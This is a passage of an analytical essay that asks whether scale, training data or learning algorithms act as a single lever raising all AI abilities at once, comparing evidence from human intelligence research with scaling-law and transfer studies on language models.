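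Working memory may still influence other abilities. People may have learned tricks for the trained tasks without enlarging their working memory, in which case the experiments never changed the supposed cause. Even if the gain of 0.3 on other memory tasks was a real increase in capacity, and each unit of capacity added half a unit to reasoning, reasoning would rise by only 0.15. The experiments make a large general benefit very unlikely, but a small one is harder to exclude. The typical programme lasted only around ten hours, but longer practice may not help much. *Training Working Memory for Two Years*, a forum summary of a longer experiment, quotes its researchers as finding no significant improvement in either of two intelligence factors.

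### Genetic variants

Genetic studies apply the same test to differences people are born with. Chance decides which of a parent's two copies of a gene a child inherits, so comparing people with different variants is a little like comparing the two groups in a randomized trial. The analogy is imperfect because unrelated people with different variants may also differ in ancestry and upbringing.

De la Fuente, Davies and colleagues (2021), in *A general dimension of genetic sharing across diverse cognitive traits*, analyzed seven tests from UK Biobank, a large British health study, with between 11,263 and 331,679 people per test. Scores on the tests correlated at 0.23 on average. The genetic influences on them correlated at 0.53, meaning that variants associated with a higher score on one test tended to be associated with higher scores on the others. A single genetic factor, which they call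 genetic g, accounted for 58% of the genetic variance across the tests. Its share ranged from 9% for reaction time to 95% for a test of joining numbered and lettered dots in alternating order.

Trzaskowski, Davis and colleagues had already reported strong genetic overlap between verbal ability, nonverbal ability, reading and mathematics in *DNA Evidence for Strong Genome-Wide Pleiotropy of Cognitive and Learning Abilities* (2013). The size of the shared factor depends on which tests are used, as it does for ordinary test scores. When de la Fuente and colleagues left out reaction time, the share rose to 67%. An online discussion of *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability* gives a lower estimate of 46.8%.

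De la Fuente and colleagues then found 30 individual regions of DNA associated with genetic g. For each region, they also calculated a statistic, Q, which is large when a variant's effects on the seven tests are out of proportion to the tests' loadings on genetic g. Twenty-four regions had a significant Q, including three of the 30. The remaining 27 of the 30 had effects consistent with acting through genetic g.

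One exception is a variant in the gene APOE, a known risk factor for Alzheimer's disease. It affected six of the tests roughly as expected from their loadings but had no detectable effect on the seventh, a verbal and numerical reasoning test on which older people in the sample did about as well as younger ones. The researchers infer from this that APOE affects how abilities decline with age. Among the other exceptions, a region on chromosome 17 was linked mainly to reaction time, and one on chromosome 3 to reasoning and planning but hardly at all to speed or memory for recent events.

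Grotzinger, de la Fuente and colleagues (2022), in *Transcriptome-wide and stratified genomic structural equation modeling identify neurobiological pathways*, extended the analysis to gene activity in brain tissue, which they estimated from people's DNA. They found 76 genes whose activity was associated with the tests in the pattern that genetic g predicts, and 62 whose associations did not fit that pattern. Because they used the same seven tests from UK Biobank, the study is not an independent replication.

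These variants are the best evidence here that something in people can affect many abilities in proportion to their loadings, but they aren't a single quantity that somebody could raise. Each association that Grotzinger and colleagues found between a gene's activity and genetic g accounts for about 0.13% of the variance in genetic g. Even if the association is entirely causal, raising the gene's activity by one standard deviation would raise genetic g by only about 0.04 standard deviations. Genetic g summarises many such influences, and the genes may do different things in the brain. A non-significant Q also doesn't prove that a variant's effects are proportional to the loadings, because departures from proportionality are hard to detect when the effects are this small.

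### Iodine, lead and effects that run by several routes

Unlike practice, which acts on skills, some influences act on the brain that learns them. A baby's brain needs thyroid hormones to develop before and after birth, and the body needs iodine to make them. Severe iodine deficiency during pregnancy can leave a child with a lasting intellectual disability. Lead is toxic to the developing nervous system, and children with more exposure tend to have lower IQ scores and more trouble with attention. Adding iodine to salt and taking lead out of petrol can therefore protect many abilities at once.

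Iodine supplements and lead reduction come closer than any training programme to a lever as the previous section defined it, since one change helps many abilities without separate work on each. But both only remove damage, so the benefit stops when the damage is gone. Extra iodine does not make a well-nourished child cleverer, and a child with no lead in the blood has no more to gain from cleaner air.

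A broad benefit also doesn't show that one quantity inside the brain went up. Severe iodine deficiency can damage hearing as well as brain development. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better hearing adds 0.30 to a child's vocabulary score, and that better brain development adds 0.10 to vocabulary, 0.30 to reasoning and 0.20 to memory. The total gains are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20, which match the first table's predictions for a rise in g of half a standard deviation. These gains would pass the proportionality test even though two separate changes produced them. A hearing aid would improve only the child's vocabulary score, not reasoning or memory.

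Schooling may work in several ways too. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests that knowledge can improve reasoning and memory by giving pupils better strategies, that lessons place heavy demands on working memory, and that mental stimulation may change the brain. Parents who want a child to do better at many things can send the child to school without knowing which of these matters most. But they cannot assume that another activity, such as a memory game, will bring the other benefits just because it raises one of the same test scores.

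Psychologists have known of a robust general factor since 1904 but have not found a dependable way to raise it in healthy, well-schooled adults. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob call education the "most consistent, robust, and durable method yet to be identified for raising intelligence", but it probably works through many separate skills. Knowing about the factor gave researchers little help in finding what does work, because they learned about schooling, iodine and lead by studying what happened when those things changed. They may lack a stronger method partly because so little in a human brain can be changed safely, so the lack does not prove that g could never be raised.

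## Scale as the lever

A defender of premise 3 can reply that scale gives AI developers a lever that psychologists lack. Developers can increase the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the number of tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) in the training data, and the amount of computation used in training. When they increase all three and keep everything else the same, the new model predicts text better. It also tends to score higher in arithmetic, translation, law and programming, although nobody worked on those subjects one by one.

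### Why a series of models is an experiment

Suppose a developer trains five models with the same design on the same text, varying only the number of parameters. If the larger models score higher, the extra parameters must be the cause, unless the difference is due to luck. The developer has set size directly and held everything else fixed, as Woodward's account of interventions requires.

A leaderboard doesn't control for other differences between models. Its larger models also tend to be newer and to come from richer companies, so the link that Ilić and Gignac found between model size and their general factor doesn't isolate the effect of size.

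*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. Researchers at the AI company DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, to find out how a developer with a fixed amount of computation should divide it between a larger model and more text. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, so with computation fixed, doubling one means halving the other.

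Keeping the recipe fixed is hard because training settings that suit one size of model can be bad for another. One such setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the model. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained small models with many combinations of settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Trying 4 or 16 combinations at each size was not enough to fit a reliable relationship between scale and performance, but trying 256 was. A developer who gives every model the same settings may therefore compare a badly tuned small model with a well-tuned large one, and attribute some of the effect of tuning to size.

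### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann and colleagues measured each model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token. To calculate it, take the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, reverse the sign, and average over many tokens. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of e⁻², or about 14%. They fitted this formula, named after the model they then built with it:

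L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, which would remain even if training were perfect. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these two terms shrink as N and D grow.

The published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the results from the colours and positions of points in a graph and refitted the formula.

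| Constant | Original estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

The program that fitted the original constants stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the models instead of adding them up. The paper also rounded β to 0.28, which alone inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical training set. The original constants implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20 for Chinchilla, based on two other methods. The corrected constants imply about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the main results also hold under three different ways of counting the models' parameters.

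Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, its loss should be

1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 = 1.974.

If a developer had ten times the computation and divided it evenly between N and D, each would rise by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The last two terms would fall to 0.055 and 0.049, bringing the loss to 1.921. Each tenfold increase in computation therefore removes about a third of the loss that can still be removed.

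Scale therefore consists of at least two quantities, model size and training data. If the developer enlarged the model forever but kept to 1.4 trillion tokens, the loss would never fall below 1.892. Two models trained with the same amount of computation can also differ in both size and data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. Some developers train a small model on far more text than that because a small model is cheaper to run.

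### From prediction error to task scores

Users want correct answers rather than low loss, and the two are only loosely related. Loss is an average over all tokens, most of which have little to do with any particular skill, so a model's arithmetic could improve greatly while its loss hardly changed. If one token in a thousand is the result of a calculation, doubling the probability the model gives to the right result would lower its loss by only ln 2/1000, or about 0.0007.

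DeepMind's own comparison illustrates this. Gopher, an earlier model, took about as much computation as Chinchilla but had four times as many parameters and was trained on a quarter of the text. The corrected formula puts Gopher's loss only about 0.02 higher. Yet on MMLU, a test of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects, equally well in two and worse in four (college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic). On another 62 tasks from the BIG-bench collection, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%, with Chinchilla doing worse on four. The breadth of the gains is impressive, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of scale, because Hoffmann and colleagues had also adjusted the mix of text, the way of dividing it into tokens and the training algorithm.

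Even when scale alone changes, different tasks can respond at different rates. Researchers often measure the response in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0. Suppose that each tenfold increase in computation adds 0.5 to the log-odds on task A and 1.5 on task B:

| Computation | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
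| Starting level | 50% | 50% |
| 10 times | 62% | 82% |
| 100 times | 73% | 95% |

A single change improves both tasks, but models that start out equally good at A and B become much better at B than at A. After enough rounds, weaker performance on A would hold back any project that needed both skills. A self-improving system that relied on scale could have this problem if AI research depended on its slowest-growing skill.

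There is some evidence that loss is a common cause of many abilities. Lourie, Cho and colleagues report a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities if they have the same loss, whatever their size, design or settings. If that holds, every change of scale affects abilities through one quantity, the loss. Lowering the loss would still not make the abilities rise evenly, and a developer cannot set it directly, only change the things that lower it.

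The condition about data is essential. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. The collection that seemed to give better results at a given loss varied with the task and with the text used to measure loss. On one question-answering task, RedPajama seemed better when the researchers measured loss on C4 and worse when they measured it on computer code.

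### Computation, size and the leading component

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto connected scale to the general factor. They collected scores on eight benchmarks for 77 models from 21 families, all of which had only been pretrained. A family is a set of models of different sizes from one developer, such as Meta's Llama 2. The first principal component of the scores accounted for nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together for about 97%.

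Within each family that they plotted, the first component rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation. The slopes varied widely:

| Family | Rise in the first component per tenfold computation |
|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 0.58 |
| Llama 2 | 0.52 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.43 |
| Falcon | 0.29 |
| BLOOM | 0.17 |
| OPT | 0.13 |

On the fitted lines, an OPT model would need roughly a hundred times as much computation to match a Llama 2 model trained with 10²³ operations. Computation is therefore a poor measure of ability unless the training recipe is known, and a developer may gain more from a better recipe than from ten times as much computation.

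A model family is closer to an experiment than a leaderboard is, because one team builds its models in much the same way. But many families contain only three to five models, and with so few points almost any steady improvement looks like a straight line. The first component also has a much larger weight on GSM8K, a school arithmetic test (0.55), than on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods (0.08). When the component rises, the accompanying gain in arithmetic is therefore about seven times the gain in truthfulness, measured in the units of the analysis.

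Ruan and colleagues also used the components to predict how models would do on harder tasks. They accurately predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent (a system that carries out tasks in several steps) from the results of models weaker than GPT-3.5. Such forecasts could succeed whether extra computation raises one underlying ability or several at once.

If scale drives the first component, the general factor in language models might reflect little more than their size. Kearns (2025) makes this argument in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a University of Oxford thesis. Kearns analysed 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 sub-tests, ranging from tracking shuffled objects to detecting sarcasm. In an ordinary factor analysis, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variance the sub-tests shared, and it correlated with the number of parameters.

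His alternative, the structured capabilities model, separates size from capability in two steps:

capability = w × log(number of parameters) + remainder,

adjusted log-odds of a correct answer = sum of (loading × capability) + remainder.

In the first step, model size affects five capabilities to different degrees. In the second, those capabilities affect the scores, with an adjustment for correct guesses on multiple-choice questions. The dominant factor disappears in this two-step model, and the three largest factors account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The first covers simple counting and parsing, and the second covers reasoning and common sense. The third covers problems with many steps and starts to rise only in larger models.

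Kearns's results do not support his conclusion that the general factor was an illusory proxy for size. He based it on an analysis that both added size and switched from raw scores to log-odds. When he switched to log-odds without adding size, he got almost the same three factors. They explained 41%, 37% and 14% of the variance, so the change of measure alone was enough to break up the dominant factor.

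A more direct check in the same thesis also goes against his conclusion. Kearns estimated how well each model should do for its number of parameters, then analysed only the difference between its actual and estimated scores. The average correlation between sub-tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from 62% to 49% of the variance in the 19 standardised tests. The number of parameters thus explains part of the general factor, but a large general factor remains. Scale as a whole may explain more, because the analysis did not include the amount of training text, which can differ greatly between models of the same size.

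The structured model predicted results on held-out sub-tests with a smaller average error than the method of Ruan and colleagues (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant. Kearns also warns against interpreting his model causally, because the study involved no interventions. The model is mainly useful here for describing how differently ability can relate to size across sub-tests. Size alone accounted for 52% of the variance on one sub-test and 12% on another.

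### Knowledge and code need different kinds of scale

Scale is at least two quantities, model size and the amount of training text, so different skills might benefit from different combinations of them. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* with models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters. At each of nine levels of computation, they compared larger models trained on less text with smaller models trained on more. They used 19 datasets, measuring knowledge with questions on facts and exam subjects, and reasoning with coding tasks.

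With the same amount of computation, models did best on knowledge when they were larger and on code when they were trained on more text. The training data might have explained this difference, since 58% of the documents were rich in facts and only 20% contained code. The researchers therefore trained more models on mixtures ranging from 11% to more than 80% code, and others on mixtures ranging from 22% to 85% factual text. At equal shares of relevant text, knowledge still needed more parameters than code. They suggest that facts are harder to compress than code, so a model needs more parameters to store them.

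Lower loss therefore cannot fully explain what a model can do. Consider two models with the same computation and the same overall loss, one larger than ideal and the other smaller. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' finding implies that they should have the same abilities, while Roberts and colleagues' results imply that the larger one should know more and the smaller one should be better at code. Both could be nearly right if the differences are small, which is plausible because loss changes slowly around the best division of computation.

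These results complicate the idea that scale is a single lever, but they don't refute it, because a developer who raises parameters and text together will improve both skills. At the lowest level of computation, the best number of parameters differed by more than 30% depending on the text used to measure loss. At the three highest levels, the difference was smaller, though still above 10%. The experiments with different mixtures used only the lowest level, so the gap between knowledge and code could also be smaller in today's much larger models.

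### Tasks that improve irregularly or get worse

Lourie, Hu and Cho also re-examined an earlier study of 46 tasks and found that scores on only 18 of them, or 39%, rose smoothly as loss fell. They sorted the other 28 into five groups: tasks whose scores fell, changed direction, were too noisy to predict, showed no trend, or rose suddenly after a long flat stretch.

The 39% figure covers only tasks that improved predictably. Scale also helped with some of the other 61%, including tasks that improved a great deal in a sudden breakthrough. Some of the irregularity came from the tests themselves. In two studies that shared ten tasks, performance on a common-sense test changed direction in one study but improved steadily in the other, which used a different number of answer choices. A reading test seemed to have no trend in one study only because that study's models were too similar in loss. Better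 measurement could therefore raise the 39% figure. Still, a developer relying on scale wants to know in advance which abilities will improve, and on this evidence loss alone predicted this poorly.

Tasks on which larger models do worse are a more serious difficulty, because they contradict the claim that scale raises every ability. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a public contest to find such tasks. They tested the entries on several series of models, with training computation from 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations, and awarded prizes to 11 of the 99 entries. People found the winning tasks easy. One was to repeat a sentence exactly, including a spelling mistake, which larger models more often corrected. Another was to answer a question using a value of π that the prompt had redefined as 462, and larger models more often used the usual value.

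The researchers suggest four causes. Larger models may rely more on text they have memorised than on the instructions in the prompt, imitate bad reasoning in their training data, solve an easier task that resembles the real one, or pick up the wrong pattern from correct examples in the prompt. The first is a side effect of improvement. A model that has learned English better assigns correct spelling a higher probability, so it is more likely to correct an error it was asked to copy.

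Several of the trends reversed in larger models. *Inverse Scaling* includes results from Google's PaLM, and *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that scores on six of the eleven tasks fell at first and then rose again. With a single worked example in the prompt, the trends on all the tasks became U-shaped or flat. On a task that required models to ignore instructions hidden in later text, however, performance improved with scale at first and then got worse. *Inverse Scaling* also shows GPT-4 correcting a spelling mistake that it had been told to copy.

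TruthfulQA results show another apparent reversal. Earlier work had found that larger models repeated more falsehoods, but Chinchilla scored 43.6% and Gopher 29.5%. Hoffmann and colleagues take this as a sign that better prediction of text can improve truthfulness. However, Chinchilla had fewer parameters as well as more training text, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

The contest was a search for bad cases, so it does not indicate how common they are. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found 115 problems in ordinary benchmarks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. These made up only 3.9% to 11.3% of the problems in each benchmark, and they occurred in four model families, including Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The paper reports a very large average effect on these problems, but selecting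 the problems on which larger models did worst will exaggerate the effect, since some of those failures are bad luck.

Without training a new model, developers can adjust how much computation a model uses while answering. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks on which increasing this quantity also makes models perform worse.

### Scale and the four conditions

Scale easily meets the first condition for a lever, that somebody can change it. Developers choose the number of parameters and tokens before training starts, within the limits of their money, computers and supply of text. The supply of text matters because enlarging the model without training it on more text soon brings little benefit.

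The second condition is that raising the quantity raises every ability in a stated set. Scale raises most abilities in most sets that researchers have tested, but at different rates and with exceptions. It works well for raising the average score on school and university subjects. Premise 3 asserts that raising the quantity improves everything, and scale does not do that, although some of the known exceptions disappeared in larger models or with a better prompt.

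Scale does best on the third condition, that the gains need no separate work on each ability. DeepMind did not write separate modules for law and chemistry. But more text is a slightly awkward case, because it adds practice in every subject, which resembles correlated investment. A larger model trained on the same text is a cleaner case, because the developer adds no new practice.

The fourth condition, that raising the quantity keeps working beyond the observed range, is the hardest to judge. The Chinchilla formula passed one such test. Chinchilla was more than four times larger than any model used to fit the formula, and it beat Gopher as expected. But the formula also implies that returns diminish and that loss has a floor, and the estimate of the floor is uncertain by about 0.03, a fifth of the gap between Chinchilla's loss and the floor. Other formulas can be more accurate. In one comparison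 in *Skaling* (2026), the Chinchilla formula had an error of 9.82 when predicting models far from those used to fit it, while an alternative had an error of 1.57. In another, the two errors were nearly equal, at 2.46 and 2.32. None of these formulas predicts which abilities would improve as loss falls further.

Training at a larger scale also produces a better new model but leaves the existing one unchanged. This fits Good's version of the explosion, in which each machine designs the next, but a machine's design skill does not by itself provide more parameters, text or computation. Somebody has to supply the chips and electricity for each tenfold step. A capable system could help by designing cheaper chips or earning money to buy more, or it could change the training recipe that the Chinchilla formula holds fixed.

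## Training data and learning algorithms as the lever

Developers can change what a model learns from and how it learns without changing its scale. If a better choice of training tasks, or a better way of learning from them, improved every ability at once, developers could make a model better at everything without using more chips.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two imaginary worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that one ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Customers want all of these abilities, so developers work on all of them. As in the earlier model of correlated investment, benchmark scores would look much the same in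 either world.

AI training has produced both narrow and broad abilities. DeepMind's AlphaGo played Go better than any person and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict web text, yet they overtook specialised programs at many language tasks.

The post reports a principal component analysis of the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, using benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight results. The first component accounted for about half the variance. Its largest weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The second component was on the borderline of what chance could produce. It gave positive weights to tests in which a model works as an agent and negative weights to tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The five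 models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which explains the word "Claudiness" in the post's title. The five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

The author sees this as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and, without similar work on advanced mathematics, its models were not exceptional at it. The component might not exist, however. The method also filled gaps in the table with the scores of the five most similar models, which could exaggerate the resemblance between models from one company.

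Epoch AI considers developers' spending on specialised training data better evidence, since nobody would need such data in the deep world. Even so, training on these data might also improve performance on many tasks they don't cover. One could check this by testing models on unusual tasks, but outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual. Researchers who train a model themselves can choose the data, so they can train it on one subject and measure how its performance on others changes.

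### Training on mathematics alone

Developers have two main ways to post-train a model to solve problems. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions, often ones that a stronger model wrote. In reinforcement learning, it attempts each problem itself, and training makes successful attempts more likely. A common version has the model attempt the same problem several times and gives each attempt an advantage:

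advantage = (reward for this attempt − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If 4 of 16 attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1, each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the steps in the correct attempts more probable and the steps in the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from that problem.

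Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared the two methods on Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model with no post-training. They used the same problems for both methods, all of them in mathematics. The supervised version imitated reasoning written by the larger Qwen3-32B, while the reinforcement learning version received only the correct final answers. The table gives percentage scores on eight of their twelve tests.

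| Test | Subject | Before | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | Competition mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| MATH500 | Competition mathematics | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA | Medicine | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
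| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | Factual accuracy | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised all twelve scores. Supervised fine-tuning lowered seven of them.

Huan and colleagues summarise such results with a Transferability Index. They calculate the relative gain on each test, (new score − old score)/old score, and average it over a group of tests. They then divide that average by the average for mathematics and multiply by 100. An index of 100 means the group gained as much as mathematics did, and a negative index means the group's scores got worse on average. For tests that need little reasoning, the index was 29.3 after reinforcement learning and −41.2 after supervised fine-tuning.

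For the other reasoning tests, they report 79.6 after reinforcement learning and 68.6 after supervised fine-tuning. Their formula and scores give 84 and 86 instead, and nearly all of that comes from ACPBench, where both versions improved about sixfold from a very low start. Without ACPBench, the figures are about 15 and zero. The jump on ACPBench probably had little to do with mathematical skill. A third version, which imitated solutions without extended reasoning, improved by less than 5 points on average in mathematics but still reached 69.3% on ACPBench. Any of this training may have taught the base model to answer in the format the test required.

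That still leaves gains of 15 points in science and 11 in programming after reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, compared with an average of 26 in mathematics. Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 existing models that other teams had trained to reason. In most of them, gains in mathematics had not carried over to other subjects, but the models trained with reinforcement learning consistently did better.

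Reinforcement learning has an advantage partly because it does less damage. The model learns from its own attempts, so training changes its behaviour less than imitating another model does. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mainly affected words that organise an argument, such as "But" and "So", while supervised fine-tuning also affected many words unrelated to the task.

*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested five skills separately: calculating, listing cases, simulating a process, recalling facts and checking for errors. Models trained with reinforcement learning kept a fairly even profile across these skills. Supervised fine-tuning raised one skill, often calculation or error-checking, while others, such as simulation and listing cases, fell below their starting levels. Neither method helped much with tasks that need little reasoning. These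 results agree with those of Huan and colleagues, but the two studies aren't independent, because they used the same base model and share an author.

The form of the training matters as well as its subject. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, fine-tuned the model Mistral-7B on short worked solutions mixed with ordinary conversation. It scored 72.4% on school arithmetic, compared with 40.7% for a version trained only on the conversation, but did worse than that version on six of eight general reasoning tests. They also examined two models given further pretraining on mathematical text. DeepSeekMath improved on six of the eight tests, but Rho-Math improved on only four.

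Long solutions, in which the solver checks and corrects its own work, had a different effect. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on just 817 of them produced a model called LIMO, which improved in relative terms by 10.2% on graduate-level science and 11.8% on a logic test. So few mathematics problems can't have taught it much science. Zhou and colleagues noticed that LIMO also wrote longer answers in other subjects, and they think the training switched on a habit of long reasoning that helps in many subjects, in which case a developer can switch it on only once. They also tried three datasets that cover more than mathematics, including code and logic, but none produced a model that generalised well across a wide range of tasks.

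### Training on one domain at a time

Mathematics might be unusual, so Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, ran the experiment with six domains. These were mathematics, code, science, logic, tables and simulation, which here means working out what a program does without running it. They trained two base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, with reinforcement learning on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time, then tested each resulting model on all six.

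In models of both sizes, performance on mathematics, code and science improved even when the training problems came from other domains, but performance on logic, simulation and tables improved little unless the training included them. Even within mathematics and code, the easier tests gained much more from training on other domains than the harder ones.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining had already covered mathematics, code and science heavily, so almost any reinforcement learning brought out abilities the model already had, whereas it had to learn logic puzzles, which are rarer in pretraining text. They cite earlier work in which even random or incorrect rewards improved mathematics scores, particularly in Qwen models. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) similarly reports that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat prompts, with a second model scoring the replies, improved mathematics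 almost as much as training on mathematics problems did. Training on chat is very unlikely to have taught the models new mathematics. A rise in mathematics scores after training on another subject is therefore poor evidence that some shared ability improved.

Cheng and colleagues' results don't fit the idea that all this training worked by raising one ability. If it had, the gains on the six sets of tests would have been in the same proportions whatever the training domain, as in the proportionality test for human abilities. But scores on the logic tests rose a lot after training on logic and little after training on anything else.

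Comparing two finished models supports the same point. Cheng and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter base model on all six domains, and another team trained the same base mainly on mathematics to produce Open-Reasoner-Zero. Open-Reasoner-Zero is better at competition mathematics, scoring 47.5% on AIME24 against the broadly trained model's 34.9%. But it scores only 0.5% on Zebra Puzzles, in which the solver combines clues about who or what goes where, while the broadly trained model scores 45.2%. The puzzles are graded with partial credit, so even guesses should earn something. So low a score may mean that Open-Reasoner-Zero often failed to put its answer in the required form, as well as failing at the logic.

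Training on harder problems in one subject can also lower performance in another. When Cheng and colleagues trained the smaller model on difficult mathematics problems instead of a mixture of easy and difficult ones, its AIME24 score rose by 5.9 points, but its score on the programming benchmark HumanEval fell by 9.2.

More recent results differ on which subjects transfer best. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, trained small models on the same six kinds of domain. Training on tables raised simulation scores by 14.6 points, while training on mathematics raised them by only 5.0, and mathematics was among the least transferable domains overall. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which covered four domains, mathematics was the most useful to train on and raised general reasoning by 25.9 points,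 but training on SQL, a language for querying databases, lowered mathematics by 4.0. Nine of the twelve pairings of a training domain with a different test domain showed some improvement. That paper's figures are for a guaranteed minimum accuracy rather than accuracy itself, which may explain part of the difference between the studies. The studies also used different tests. How far a subject transfers seems to depend on the model and on what else researchers measure.

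Yang and colleagues also estimated transfer from inside the model. During training, each batch of problems yields a gradient, a list of numbers that describes how the error on those problems would change if each parameter changed slightly. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients for two domains. A small training step of size η on domain A then changes the error on domain B by about

−η × (g_A · g_B),

where the dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If the gradients point the same way, training on A also helps with B. If they are at right angles, B stays as it was, and if they point in opposite directions, B gets worse. In the deep world, the gradients for all domains would be closely aligned. Yang and colleagues found that the alignment was small throughout, though gradients from single batches contain a lot of noise, which makes even related domains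 look unrelated. The differences in alignment still carried useful information. Choosing what to train on next partly by alignment improved average accuracy by up to 2.8 points over a method that considered only how fast the model was learning each domain.

### Comparing models with the same base

Experiments like these are expensive, so researchers have also looked for causes in leaderboard scores. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, analysed more than 1,500 models on six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They grouped models that different people had fine-tuned from the same base model. Models in a group have the same size and pretraining, so neither size nor pretraining can explain why one scores higher than another.

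The method assumes that each capability is a weighted sum of the capabilities that influence it, plus an independent part:

z_i = Σ_j w_ji z_j + ε_i.

Here z_i is the level of capability i, w_ji is the strength of capability j's influence on it, and ε_i is the independent part. Influence can run in only one direction, without loops. The strengths may differ between base models, but a given mixture of capabilities must always produce the same benchmark scores. The method identifies the capabilities and which influence which by comparing how scores vary among models derived from different base models.

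Jin and colleagues found that, in descendants of four Llama and Qwen models, general reasoning influences instruction-following, which in turn influences advanced mathematics. If each link had a strength of 0.5, an invented number, raising general reasoning by one unit would raise instruction-following by 0.5 and mathematics by 0.25. Raising mathematics would not change the other two.

The most important link for this idea is also the least secure. When Jin and colleagues added two smaller base models, the first capability in the chain became a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction-following. They also conclude that pretraining largely determines general reasoning, so someone who can only fine-tune a model has little control over it.

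The link from instruction-following to mathematics held up better. They tested it by fine-tuning three models on about 500 instruction-following examples, and scores on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark went up. But they warn that such gains may come from the models getting better at following the test's instructions rather than at mathematics.

Fine-tuning can also affect the same ability differently in different models. Burnell and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models tended to reason better than others, but they compared models that differed in many other ways. *Sloth* (2024) compared base models with their own instruction-tuned versions and found that tuning improved reasoning in some models and harmed it in others, with no clear rule.

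### More varied training

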